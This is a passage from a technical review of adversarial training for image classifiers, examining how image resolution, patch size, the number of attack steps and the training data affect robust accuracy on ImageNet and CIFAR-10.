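One could separate the two effects by attacking the 288-pixel image only with enlarged copies of 224-pixel perturbations. The attacker would then have no more freedom than at 224 pixels, so any change in robust accuracy would come from the image and the network's response to it. Singh and colleagues did not run this test.

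### The l2 result depends on the budget

For l2 attacks, Singh and colleagues scaled the budget with resolution, to about 3.4 at 384 pixels, and robustness improved only marginally. The models with a convolutional stem kept nearly the same l2 robust accuracy even at much higher resolutions, although none of the models had been trained against l2 attacks.

If the budget were fixed at 2, true robust accuracy at the higher resolutions would be at least as high, so increasing the resolution might appear to help more.

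### Objects look smaller at test time than in training

The clean gain probably comes from the way researchers crop images, which is unrelated to attacks. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) traced the gain to this cropping. When training on ImageNet, researchers usually take a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels. At test time, they shrink the whole photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keep the central 224-pixel square. Training crops zoom in more on average, so objects look larger in training than in testing.

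Take a dog that spans 100 pixels in a square photograph 500 pixels wide. In the 224-pixel test image it spans 51 pixels. A training crop with half the photograph's side length would enlarge it to 90. In general, if a training crop has σ times the side length of the photograph, the ratio of the two apparent sizes is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

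where $K_{\text{image}}$ is the shorter side of the resized test photograph, 256 pixels here, and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the training resolution, 224. Touvron and colleagues average this over the random crops and get about 0.80. Raising the test resolution by a factor of 1/0.80, to 280 pixels, should therefore cancel the average mismatch. At 288 pixels the dog spans 66 pixels, or about four of a transformer's 16-pixel patches instead of three.

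Their measurements fit this well. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training at 224 pixels classified 77.0% of test images correctly at that size, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. The decline at large sizes has a separate cause. The network averages its final features over a 7 × 7 grid at 224 pixels and a 14 × 14 grid at 448. Averages over more places vary less, so the classifier receives values outside the range it was trained on. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the classifier and the last normalization layer, the best accuracy rose to 79.0%, at 384 pixels.

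They also trained a ResNet-50 with random crops of a fixed size, which removes the random zoom. Testing this network at 256 pixels raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 75.2%, and testing at 384 pixels lowered it to 71.7%. The random zoom therefore explains most of the gain, and extra detail or other factors explain only a small part. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) supports this with networks trained at several resolutions at once. Such training tends to raise accuracy at the high resolutions and lower it at the lowest, and both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the size mismatch.

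The clean accuracy of the robust ConvNeXt-B peaks at 288 pixels, close to the predicted 280. Singh and colleagues cite Touvron and colleagues for the effect on clean accuracy in standard models, but they describe their own basic augmentation only as random cropping, without saying whether the crops were rescaled. If the crops weren't rescaled, the mismatch in adversarial training would be smaller. The mismatch could still have come from earlier training, since Singh and colleagues started from models trained in the ordinary way, which usually involves rescaled crops.

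The same mismatch may explain the robust gain. When an object appears at a familiar size, the network will probably score the correct class further above the others, which leaves an attacker a wider gap to close. This would also fit the poor result at 192 pixels, where objects would look only about 0.69 times as large as in training. One could test this by adversarially training a model without the random zoom and checking whether the gain at 256 or 288 pixels disappears.

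### Why the plain ViT-S gains least

The plain ViT-S gained little robust accuracy partly because its clean accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. If the fraction of clean accuracy it retained under attack had stayed constant, its robust accuracy would have risen by 0.4 points, but it rose by 0.2. A full explanation must also cover why larger images improve its clean accuracy less than that of most other models.

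Four of the small models allow a rough comparison of stems and token mixing. The entries are percentage-point gains in robust accuracy at 4/255, at each model's best resolution.

| How the model mixes tokens | Plain patches | Convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (ViT-S) | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Convolutions (Isotropic ConvNeXt-S) | +2.2 | +2.2 |

In this experiment, only the combination of plain 16-pixel patches and attention with interpolated position embeddings does badly. Neither part can be the whole explanation, because the Isotropic ConvNeXt-S also uses plain 16-pixel patches and has one of the two largest gains, while the ViT-S with a convolutional stem uses attention with interpolated position embeddings and gains 1.2 points.

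One hypothesis is that interpolating the position embeddings disturbs the position information, and that the convolutional stem partly compensates. The stem's convolutions overlap, so each token contains some information about its surroundings, and the model may rely less on position embeddings to relate neighbouring patches. Isotropic ConvNeXt needs no interpolation because a convolution covers the same number of neighbours at any grid size.

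Experiments in *LookHere* (2024) give this idea some indirect support. The paper introduces a vision transformer with directed attention, whose variants improved adversarial robustness and benefited more from fine-tuning at high resolution than a transformer with a common rotary position encoding. It suggests more varied attention heads as a possible reason for the better robustness. These results suggest that how a model handles position can affect both its robustness and its response to larger images, though the experiments did not test interpolated embeddings in an adversarially trained model.

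Another possibility is that relevant tokens receive too little attention at the higher resolution. Attention weights sum to one over 197 tokens in training and over 257 at 256 pixels, including the class token, so each relevant token may receive less weight. That would affect both versions of the ViT-S, so it would explain their difference only if the convolutional stem produces tokens that are easier to tell apart.

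The two versions were also trained differently. The one with the stem had another 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training began, and it was already the better model at 224 pixels. In slides on the same work, Singh and colleagues note that models with a convolutional stem lose robustness more slowly at high resolutions than models with plain patches, so the difference appears in more than one measurement. But the plain ViT-B that they trained for 50 epochs also improved at 256 pixels, so plain patches and attention do not always prevent a gain. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the net change for the ViT-S was only eight images. Retraining only the position embeddings at 256 pixels would test the first hypothesis with little compute.

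### Robust CLIP encoders and other later work

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment by Singh and colleagues yet. Later work on large robust models has mostly changed the training resolution along with the test resolution. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and Li, 2024) trained its largest vision transformers adversarially at 84 pixels, then at 224 and finally at 336, so its results at 336 pixels come from models that had already adapted to that size.

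The same problem affects ΔCLIP, a CLIP-type image encoder that Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained from scratch on web images and captions (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025). At 336 pixels, it classified 74.8% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet labels, and 60.0% under an l-infinity attack of 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model in their comparison had almost the same clean accuracy, 74.9%, but only 42.5% robust accuracy.

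That 17.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of larger images, because ΔCLIP is also a bigger network with far more adversarial training on different data, and its last training stage, at 336 pixels, used a budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues do not report the same weights at both 224 and 336 pixels. They do list two versions of OpenAI's original CLIP. The 336-pixel version has 1.1 points more clean accuracy than the standard one, but it scored zero under attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether higher resolution improves robust accuracy.

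*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers robust transformer and ConvNeXt encoders, which would make a good set for repeating the experiment. However, all its evaluations use 224-pixel images, even for an undefended ConvNeXt encoder trained at 256 pixels.

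## Adversarial training at higher resolution

The robust networks that Singh and colleagues tested on larger images were trained at 224 pixels. Training on larger images lets the weights adapt to the longer token sequence, but it also lets the attack used in training change more values, 442,368 at 384 pixels compared with 150,528 at 224. Each attack step also takes more computation, because a network with 16-pixel patches has to process 576 tokens instead of 196.

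How much detail the network gains from higher-resolution training depends on the resolution of the original photographs. If a photograph is 500 pixels on each side, a random crop with half that side length has 250 pixels per side. Training at 224 pixels shrinks this crop slightly, while training at 384 pixels enlarges it, which gives the attack more values to change but adds no detail.

Robust accuracy rises by less than five points in the experiments that come closest to isolating training resolution. Recent high-resolution models show much larger gains, but they also used bigger networks, more data and stronger training attacks.

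### Larger images compared with deeper and wider networks

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) includes one of the few experiments that change only the resolution. The paper is mainly about the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its linear layers. The usual choice, ReLU, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which gives both the training attack and the weight updates poor gradients. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function, raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% without extra computation.

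They then scaled up the smooth network in three ways. They trained each version for 100 epochs with a one-step attack and tested it with 200-step PGD, both at a perturbation budget of 4/255. All accuracies are percentages.

| Network | R | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 69.7 | 42.3 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 299 | 70.9 | 43.8 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 380 | 71.6 | 44.1 | 61.6 |
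| ResNet-101 (2 times deeper) | 224 | 72.9 | 45.5 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-152 (3 times deeper) | 224 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d (4 times wider) | 224 | 73.6 | 45.1 | 61.3 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d (deeper and wider) | 380 | 78.2 | 51.2 | 65.5 |

Raising the resolution from 224 to 299 pixels improved robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Going from 299 to 380 added another 0.3, which is hardly more than the sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Increasing depth gained more accuracy with less compute. A convolutional network's compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so the 380-pixel network uses about 2.9 times as much compute per image as the 224-pixel one and gains 1.8 points, while ResNet-101 uses about twice as much and gains 3.2. The benefits seem to combine, since the separate gains from depth, width and resolution add up to 8.3 points and the three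 changes together gained 8.9.

About two thirds of the gain in robust accuracy at 380 pixels is associated with better clean accuracy. If the network had kept 60.7% of its correct answers under attack at both resolutions, the 1.9 extra points of clean accuracy would have added 1.2 points of robust accuracy. The apparent size of objects probably doesn't explain the gain. Researchers usually enlarge test images along with training images, and if Xie and colleagues did so, the ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training was the same at all three resolutions.

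Xie and colleagues called the result surprising because many researchers expected larger images to weaken robustness by giving the attacker more pixels to change. They suggest two causes. A larger image allows a stronger attack during training, which should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. It also increases the network's capacity to learn useful features, which should raise both. Clean accuracy rose, so the second effect must have been larger than any loss from the first. Another of their experiments suggests that the first effect is small, since giving the training attack a second step improved the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

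"Capacity" could mean finer detail in the image or simply more computation, since the network applies the same filters at more positions. Training on 224-pixel images enlarged to 380 pixels would separate the two, because it adds computation and pixel values that an attacker can change without adding detail. Xie and colleagues did not try this, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test. They saw no benefit from enlarging CIFAR-10 images, but got better results with original ImageNet photographs than with shrunken ones. Their attacks were much weaker, but their results favour detail as the explanation.

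The ReLU version of the ResNet-50 gained more from larger images, with robust accuracy rising from 33.0% to 36.9% at 380 pixels. It was still less robust than the smooth network at 224 pixels, so changing the activation function improved robustness more than nearly tripling the number of pixels.

Xie and colleagues obtained their best result, 58.6%, with EfficientNet-L1, a large convolutional network. The best earlier model they cite reached 47.0%. EfficientNets generally grow in depth, width and resolution together, so the improvement from smaller to larger models does not show how much resolution contributed. Vision transformers, including some trained with AdvXL, a method published in 2024, have since exceeded 58.6% by a wide margin.

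### AdvXL's three stages

Adversarially training a very large transformer at full resolution from the start takes an enormous amount of compute. Wang and Li designed AdvXL to do most of the training on small images with a weak attack, and to use larger images and a stronger attack only near the end. They trained their ViT-H/14, a "Huge" model with 14-pixel patches, in three stages. Both robustness tests allowed perturbations of up to 4/255.

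| Stage | R | N | Attack steps | Images processed | Clean accuracy afterwards | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 36 | 2 | 5.12 billion | – | – |
| 2 | 224 | 256 | 3 | 38.4 million | 83.3 | 68.2 (PGD, 20 steps) |
| 3 | 336 | 576 | 3 | 6.4 million | 83.9 | 69.8 (AutoAttack) |

In the first stage, the model processes each image as a 6 × 6 grid of patches. The images come from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and the model goes through each one about four times on average. The images don't have class labels, so a frozen text encoder turns their captions into vectors, and the image encoder learns to match each image with its own caption under an attack designed to break that match.

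The second stage increases the number of tokens sevenfold and adds an attack step. The third raises the resolution again. The second stage uses as many images as 30 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and the third as many as 5 passes. This suggests that the model trained on ImageNet in both stages, although the paper lists the two datasets together.

Wang and Li estimate that using full resolution and the strong attack for all 5.12 billion images would take about 20 times as much compute as this schedule. The 336-pixel stage accounts for about 2.5% of the schedule's total.

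The rise from 68.2% to 69.8% can't be attributed to the move to 336 pixels alone, because the third stage adds training as well as resolution. The first figure was also measured with 20 steps of PGD and the second with AutoAttack, which usually breaks more images, so the true gain may be larger than 1.6 points. The AutoAttack figure comes from only 5,000 images. A fair test would compare the third stage with training on another 6.4 million images at 224 pixels and evaluate both models with the same attack.

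### What the ablations attribute to resolution

Wang and Li's smaller experiments are more informative. They trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, with 200 epochs of pre-training and 20 epochs of fine-tuning at 224 pixels. Only the pre-training input differed between runs. They either shrank the image or kept it at 224 pixels and discarded some of its patches, either at random or by keeping only one large block. They measured robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

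| Pre-training input | N | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, all patches | 196 | 1.00 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels | 100 | 0.50 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 49 | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 36 | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| 224 pixels, one block of half the patches | 98 | 0.50 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| 224 pixels, random half of the patches | 98 | 0.50 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
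| 224 pixels, one block of a quarter of the patches | 49 | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| 224 pixels, random quarter of the patches | 49 | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Doubling the pre-training resolution from 112 to 224 pixels raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points but took four times the compute. Training at 160 pixels achieved most of that gain. Clean accuracy rose almost in proportion, so the fraction of it retained under attack barely changed, from 71.9% at 112 pixels to 72.2% at 224.

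The three runs with 49 tokens make an unusually clean comparison. They have the same patch size, token count and number of values that the attack can usefully change, since pixels in discarded patches have no effect on the output, but differ in what the patches show. The 112-pixel image shows the whole scene coarsely, while the other two runs show a quarter of it in full detail. The 112-pixel run did best, by 3.2 points over the block and 6.0 over the random patches. At a fixed number of tokens, covering the whole scene mattered more during pre-training than showing it in full detail.

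Every run in the table ended at 224 pixels, which was clearly important. Without fine-tuning, the model pre-trained at 112 pixels had a robust accuracy of only 39.3%, compared with 52.5% after it. The fine-tuning changed both the resolution and the attack, but another run helps to separate them:

| Model pre-trained at 112 pixels with a one-step attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
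| No fine-tuning | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuned at 224 pixels, one attack step | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned at 224 pixels, two attack steps | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuned at 224 pixels, three attack steps | 73.0 | 52.5 |

Of the 13.2-point gain, 11.3 points came from fine-tuning on larger images with a one-step attack, and the stronger attack added 1.9. The extra epochs probably explain little of this, since spending the same compute on longer pre-training gave significantly worse results. The 11.3 points do not isolate the benefit of training at 224 pixels instead of 112, because the main text does not give the resolution at which Wang and Li tested the model without fine-tuning. If they tested it at 224 pixels, it had to handle four times as many tokens as in training, and the fine-tuning may mostly have repaired that mismatch.

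### Larger models and web-scale data

The ViT-H/14 reaches 68.2% after its second stage, 15.7 points above the smaller ViT-B/16 at 52.5%. Larger images cannot explain the gap, because both models finished training at 224 pixels and faced the same test attack, and the ViT-H/14 had the lower pre-training resolution.

Four versions of ViT-L/16 show the gains that larger datasets and longer training can bring. All used 112 pixels and one attack step in pre-training, then 224 pixels and three steps in fine-tuning, so patch size, token count and resolution were identical. The model reached 54.7% when trained on ImageNet alone and 56.1% with ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times larger, for the same number of images processed. Tripling the length of pre-training raised this to 58.3%, and using 2.56 billion images from the web collection LAION-400M raised it to 62.2%, 7.5 points above the ImageNet-only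 version.

The last step, to ViT-H/14, changed the model size, patch size, pre-training resolution, number of attack steps and dataset together, so the 6.0-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. A still larger model, ViT-g/14, was trained in the same three stages and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack. Wang and Li released both models. The best earlier model in their comparison, a large Swin transformer, reached 59.6%. More recently, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied factors other than resolution on ImageNet, including the amount of synthetic data, model size and training strategy.

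Robust vision-language encoders use similar schedules. Wang and colleagues trained their ΔCLIP encoder with two attack steps at 112 pixels, three at 224 and four at 336. Its 14-pixel patches give 64, 256 and 576 tokens at these resolutions. Training on an image takes about 15 times as much compute in the last stage as in the first, assuming one pass per attack step, one for the weight update, and compute per pass proportional to the token count. The researchers chose 336 pixels to match LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images using a CLIP encoder, not to improve robustness. The number of attack steps rose with the resolution, which is another reason not to attribute ΔCLIP's robustness to larger images alone.

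### One attack step or two

Training with a weak attack can make a better network score lower than a worse one. Debenedetti and colleagues saw this with XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of tokens, so its compute grows only linearly with the token count. They trained three sizes at 224 pixels with a one-step attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.8% for XCiT-S12 (26 million parameters) to 45.2% for XCiT-M12 (46 million), then fell to 43.8% for XCiT-L12 (104 million).

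When Debenedetti and colleagues retrained XCiT-L12 with two attack steps instead of one, it became the most robust of the three models, so these results may not mean that robustness peaks at a medium size. The change raised its robust accuracy by 3.8 points, to 47.6%. That is about as much as the ReLU version of the ResNet-50 gained from 380-pixel images, and about twice what the smooth version gained.

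The problem became apparent because two attacks ranked the models differently. Under ten steps of PGD, the one-step XCiT-L12 looked slightly more robust than XCiT-M12, with 52.2% robust accuracy against 51.5%. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of APGD, it was less robust, with 46.1% against 47.6%. Its robust accuracy fell to 43.8% under the full AutoAttack. A probable explanation is that the network had partly learned from one-step training to mislead simple gradient attacks instead of resisting perturbations.

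A related failure appeared when the perturbation budget in training doubled to 8/255. With one-step training, even the small XCiT-S12 showed strong label leaking, in which a network learns to recognize the correct label from the pattern of the perturbation. This can happen because the attack uses that label to compute the perturbation. The network then does well on those training images without learning to resist other attacks. Training with two steps solved the problem and gave 25.0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

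Higher resolution might cause a similar problem. A one-step attack assumes that the gradient at the starting point stays accurate over the full step. In a larger image, more values change at once, so the network's activations may change more and the gradient may become inaccurate sooner. A 384-pixel network trained with a one-step attack could then look less robust than a 224-pixel one only because its training attack was too weak.

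The test attack can cause the opposite error, since ten steps of PGD would have ranked the one-step XCiT-L12 above XCiT-M12. The 1.8-point gain reported by Xie and colleagues is therefore less certain, because they trained with one step at every resolution and tested with PGD instead of AutoAttack. They checked that their test attack had converged on the 224-pixel network, where robust accuracy fell from 48.7% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. But a different attack could still find more errors, and it could find more of these additional errors in the 380-pixel network than in the 224-pixel one.

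### Measuring how well a short attack works

To find out why some networks gain more from cheap adversarial training, Debenedetti and colleagues compared short attacks with a much longer one. For an attack of k steps, they defined

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_O)}{L(x+\delta_O)}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation that the short attack finds, $\delta_O$ is the one from 200 steps of PGD, and L is the loss. If the long attack raises the loss to 2.0 and a one-step attack raises it to 1.8, then $d_1$ is −0.1, so the short attack falls 10% short. The closer $d_k$ is to zero, the less a network's training loses by using k steps.

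This works only if the long attack comes close to the true maximum loss. On both the robust XCiT-S12 and a robust ResNet-50, attacks on individual images from 20 random starting points all reached very similar losses, and the loss stopped rising at around 100 steps.

The researchers then measured $d_k$ for 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps on all 50,000 validation images at intervals throughout training. Short attacks came closer to the long one on XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt than on the ResNet-50, so the advantage is not specific to transformers. Short attacks were least effective on an XCiT-S12 trained with the standard transformer recipe, which uses heavy data augmentation and low weight decay. That network's robust accuracy was 29.4%, compared with 41.8% for the same architecture with light augmentation and higher weight decay.

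The XCiT-S12 with the lighter recipe had slightly higher clean accuracy, 72.3% against 72.0%, and was far more robust under AutoAttack. Its high loss after one step is therefore unlikely to be a sign of weakness, although badly trained networks are also easy to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues propose that effective short attacks may produce robust networks by giving them harder training examples. Causation could also run the other way, since a robust network may have a smoother loss surface, on which one step gets close to the maximum. Their comparison of the two recipes fits both explanations because it changes the augmentation and weight decay along with the attack's effectiveness. The XCiT-L12 result is more direct evidence for the first, because there the researchers changed only the training attack and robust accuracy rose.

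These networks were trained at 224 pixels, so the measurements do not show whether short attacks become less effective on larger images. Computing $d_1$ and $d_2$ for one transformer trained at both 224 and 384 pixels would test this. If the short attack were less effective relative to longer attacks at 384 pixels, the 384-pixel model would need more attack steps in training before its robust accuracy could be compared fairly with that of the 224-pixel model.

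## Robust accuracy with smaller patches and more tokens

Unlike a higher resolution, smaller patches add tokens without giving the attacker more pixel values to change. Adversarially training the same transformer on 224-pixel images with patches of 32, 16 and 8 pixels would show fairly directly whether smaller patches help it keep its accuracy under attack.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of patch size on robust accuracy. Researchers have built robust transformers with patches of 16, 14, 4 and 2 pixels, but the architecture, the training data or the image size changed along with the patch size. The most robust transformers for small images use very small patches, but it is unknown how much of their robustness comes from the patches.

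If ViT-B/8 proved more robust than ViT-B/16 in a well-controlled comparison, the cause could still be either its smaller patches or its extra computation. The two models have almost the same number of weights, but ViT-B/8 applies them to four times as many tokens, so it does at least four times as much computation per image. Separating these explanations would require a third model with 16-pixel patches and enough extra layers or width to match the compute of ViT-B/8.

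### Fitting transformers to 32-pixel images

A transformer with 16-pixel patches would get only four tokens from a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, so anyone using a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet has to shrink its patches first.

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) reduced the patch size of a ViT-B from 16 × 16 to 4 × 4 pixels by resampling its patch embedding. The embedding holds a 16 × 16 grid of weights per colour for each entry of a token, and they downsampled each grid to 4 × 4, so the model processed a CIFAR-10 image as 64 tokens. After 40 epochs of adversarial training with ten attack steps, it had a clean accuracy of 83.2% and a robust accuracy of 49.1% under AutoAttack, at the standard CIFAR-10 l-infinity budget of 8/255.

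XCiT needed a different method because it makes its tokens with four 3 × 3 convolutions in a row. Each has a stride of 2, which halves the side length of its input, so together they give a patch size of 2⁴ = 16. Debenedetti and colleagues set the stride of the first two convolutions to 1, which reduces the patch size to 2² = 4. This also shrinks the region of the image that each token covers from 31 × 31 pixels to 11 × 11. They pre-trained the models adversarially on ImageNet at 8/255 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Robust accuracy was 56.1% for XCiT-S12 and 57.6% for the larger XCiT-L12.

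Debenedetti and colleagues trained all their ImageNet models with 16-pixel patches, so they did not test the effect of patch size on that dataset. XCiT would have been convenient for such a test because changing a single stride would give it 8-pixel patches on 224-pixel images, and its attention needs relatively little compute for long sequences.

Neither Debenedetti and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues tried a second patch size on CIFAR-10, and both groups found that other choices can change robust accuracy by ten points or more. Debenedetti and colleagues got 39.5% robust accuracy from XCiT-S12 when they trained it from scratch, 47.9% when they added synthetic images, and 56.1% when they pre-trained it on ImageNet instead. Mo and colleagues found that ordinary pre-training on ImageNet raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B by about 16 points on average. Without gradient clipping, which caps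 the size of the gradient in each weight update, the same model ended at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Mo and colleagues propose a method that erases the attacker's perturbation from randomly chosen patches during the first epochs of training. The share of patches treated this way falls steadily from all to none. A companion method randomly blocks the gradient through attention layers over the same period. Neither method changes the patch size. Together they raised ViT-B's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.1% to 50.0%. On ImageNet, with only ten epochs of training, the gain was much larger, from 28.8% to 34.6% at a budget of 4/255.

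### Two-pixel patches and 50 million generated images

For years the most robust CIFAR-10 models were WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with wider layers than usual. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) surpassed them in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using transformers with 2×2-pixel patches. Each patch has 12 values, and a 32-pixel image becomes 256 tokens, compared with the 196 that ViT-B/16 uses for a 224-pixel image.

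They took most of the training recipe from earlier work on WideResNets. Four fifths of the training images came from a set of 50 million CIFAR-style images generated by a diffusion model called EDM. They trained with TRADES, whose loss has one part for accuracy on unaltered images and another that penalizes the model when an attack changes its output. A weight β sets the balance between the two parts. The table compares their models with the strongest standard WideResNet trained on the same number of generated images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

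| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.9 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.8 | 72.2 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.8 | about 75 |

At 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 leads the WideResNet by 0.6 points, or 62 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. This lead is only slightly larger than the sampling error of either figure. It also depends partly on tuning. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 for the transformer, and with β = 5, which suits WideResNets, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both models score 42.7%.

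The efficiency result is more convincing. ViT-B/2 matches the WideResNet with a third of the parameters and 21.85 GFLOPs (billions of operations) per image instead of 38.81. The transformers also improved a good deal with longer training. After 10,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 was about 1.3 points more robust than an even larger WideResNet that other researchers had trained for as long on 300 million higher-quality generated images.

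Wu and colleagues replaced the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with the newer Lion. To check that Lion was not responsible for the transformer's lead, they also trained a smaller WideResNet with it, and robust accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 67.4%. The transformer did need Lion, since ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of only 75.1% with SGD. They list no robust accuracy for ViT-B/2 with SGD. Mo and colleagues, however, had found that their ViT-B with 4-pixel patches did better with SGD than with AdamW, a common optimizer for transformers. They started from ImageNet weights and clipped gradients, so the smaller patches in ViT-B/2 are only one possible reason for the disagreement.

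Generated images affected ViT-B/2's robust accuracy far more than the optimizer affected the WideResNet's. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on only the original CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.9%. With 80% generated images, it was 73.5%. Both runs used the same patch size, token count and resolution, so the difference of almost 17 points comes from the training data.

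They did not vary the patch size. Their results show that adversarial training works well with 2-pixel patches, but a ViT-B/4 trained in the same way might have done equally well, or much worse. Testing this would have taken them little compute. At their reported speed, and counting an epoch as 50,000 images, 2,000 epochs of ViT-B/2 took about 2.6 hours on their cluster of Google TPUs. ViT-B/4 has a quarter of the tokens and should take less time.

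### Comparing 4-pixel and 2-pixel patches across papers

Comparing the ViT-B of Mo and colleagues with ViT-B/2 is an imperfect substitute for that experiment. The two models have the same depth and width and take images of the same size, but the ViT-B of Mo and colleagues uses 4-pixel patches and has a robust accuracy of 49.1%, while ViT-B/2 uses 2-pixel patches and has 71.3%.

Much of this 22-point gap comes from the data. Without generated images, the gap is about 4 points: ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% under PGD, and the 4-pixel model scored 53.0% under a PGD attack with half as many steps. But this comparison may understate the advantage of smaller patches, because the 4-pixel model had ImageNet pre-training and Wu and colleagues mention none for ViT-B/2.

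The gap is wider among models without pre-training. The XCiT-S12 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained from scratch with 4-pixel patches reached 39.5% robust accuracy, about 17 points less than ViT-B/2 trained without generated images. Part of this difference comes from testing with different attacks, since Mo and colleagues' ViT-B scored about 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Smaller patches could explain the rest, but ViT-B/2 also has three times as many parameters as XCiT-S12, uses a different kind of attention and was trained for more than three times as many epochs.

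The apparent advantage of 2-pixel patches ranges from 4 to 13 points, depending on which 4-pixel model is used for comparison. The models in each comparison also differ in several other ways, so these results are consistent with a real benefit from smaller patches or with no benefit.

### Swin and ViT on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the closest thing to a comparison of patch sizes is between ViT-B and Swin-B, which have almost the same number of parameters (87 and 88 million). ViT-B normally cuts the image into 16-pixel patches. Swin-B starts with 4-pixel patches, which gives 3,136 tokens at 224 pixels, then merges neighbouring tokens in stages until 49 remain.

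Several groups have adversarially trained both. *MIMIR* (2023) collects many of the results and adds some from its own method, which first trains the transformer to reconstruct an image's hidden patches from visible patches under attack. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training | ViT-B | Swin-B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, 10 epochs, basic recipe | 28.8 | 37.9 | +9.1 |
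| Mo and colleagues, 10 epochs, with their two methods | 34.6 | 38.6 | +4.0 |
| EasyRobust, a public training library, 120 epochs | 43.0 | 47.4 | +4.4 |
| Another earlier recipe in *MIMIR*, 300 epochs | 49.7 | 56.2 | +6.5 |
| *MIMIR*, 300 epochs for ViT-B, 150 for Swin-B | 54.3 | 55.9 | +1.6 |

Swin-B leads in every comparison, as expected if small patches improve robustness. But Swin-B also limits attention to small windows in each layer, and its merging steps produce features at several scales, as in a convolutional network. Either difference could explain the lead. The gap is smallest with the recipe that gives ViT-B its best result, so some of it may reflect how hard a plain ViT is to train adversarially.

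The order reverses on CIFAR-10, where Mo and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 49.1% for ViT-B and 46.9% for Swin-B. ViT-B used 4-pixel patches there. If Swin-B also kept its usual 4-pixel patches, it lost its lead when the patch sizes were equal, which would support the idea that small patches explain its advantage on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues offer another explanation, that Swin's multi-scale design suits large images with objects of many sizes but helps little on 32-pixel images. Training a Swin-B with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, or a ViT-B with 8-pixel patches, would help decide between the two explanations.

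Their experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with large images, agree with the ImageNet results. At a budget of 8/255, Swin-B reached 74.6% and ViT-B 67.0%. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of about 500 images and a sampling error of 2 points, but the 7.6-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

Convolutional networks can also be used to test whether cutting the image into separate patches matters at all. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) replaced the overlapping first layer of a ResNet-50 with one that processes separate patches, then adversarially trained both networks for 16 epochs against l-infinity perturbations. Robust accuracy at 4/255 barely changed, from 28.1% to 27.4% on 1,000 images. Robust accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, which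 neither network was trained against, rose from 16.7% to 35.4%. When both networks used the smooth activation function GELU, the patches also raised l-infinity robust accuracy, from 29.6% to 33.4%.

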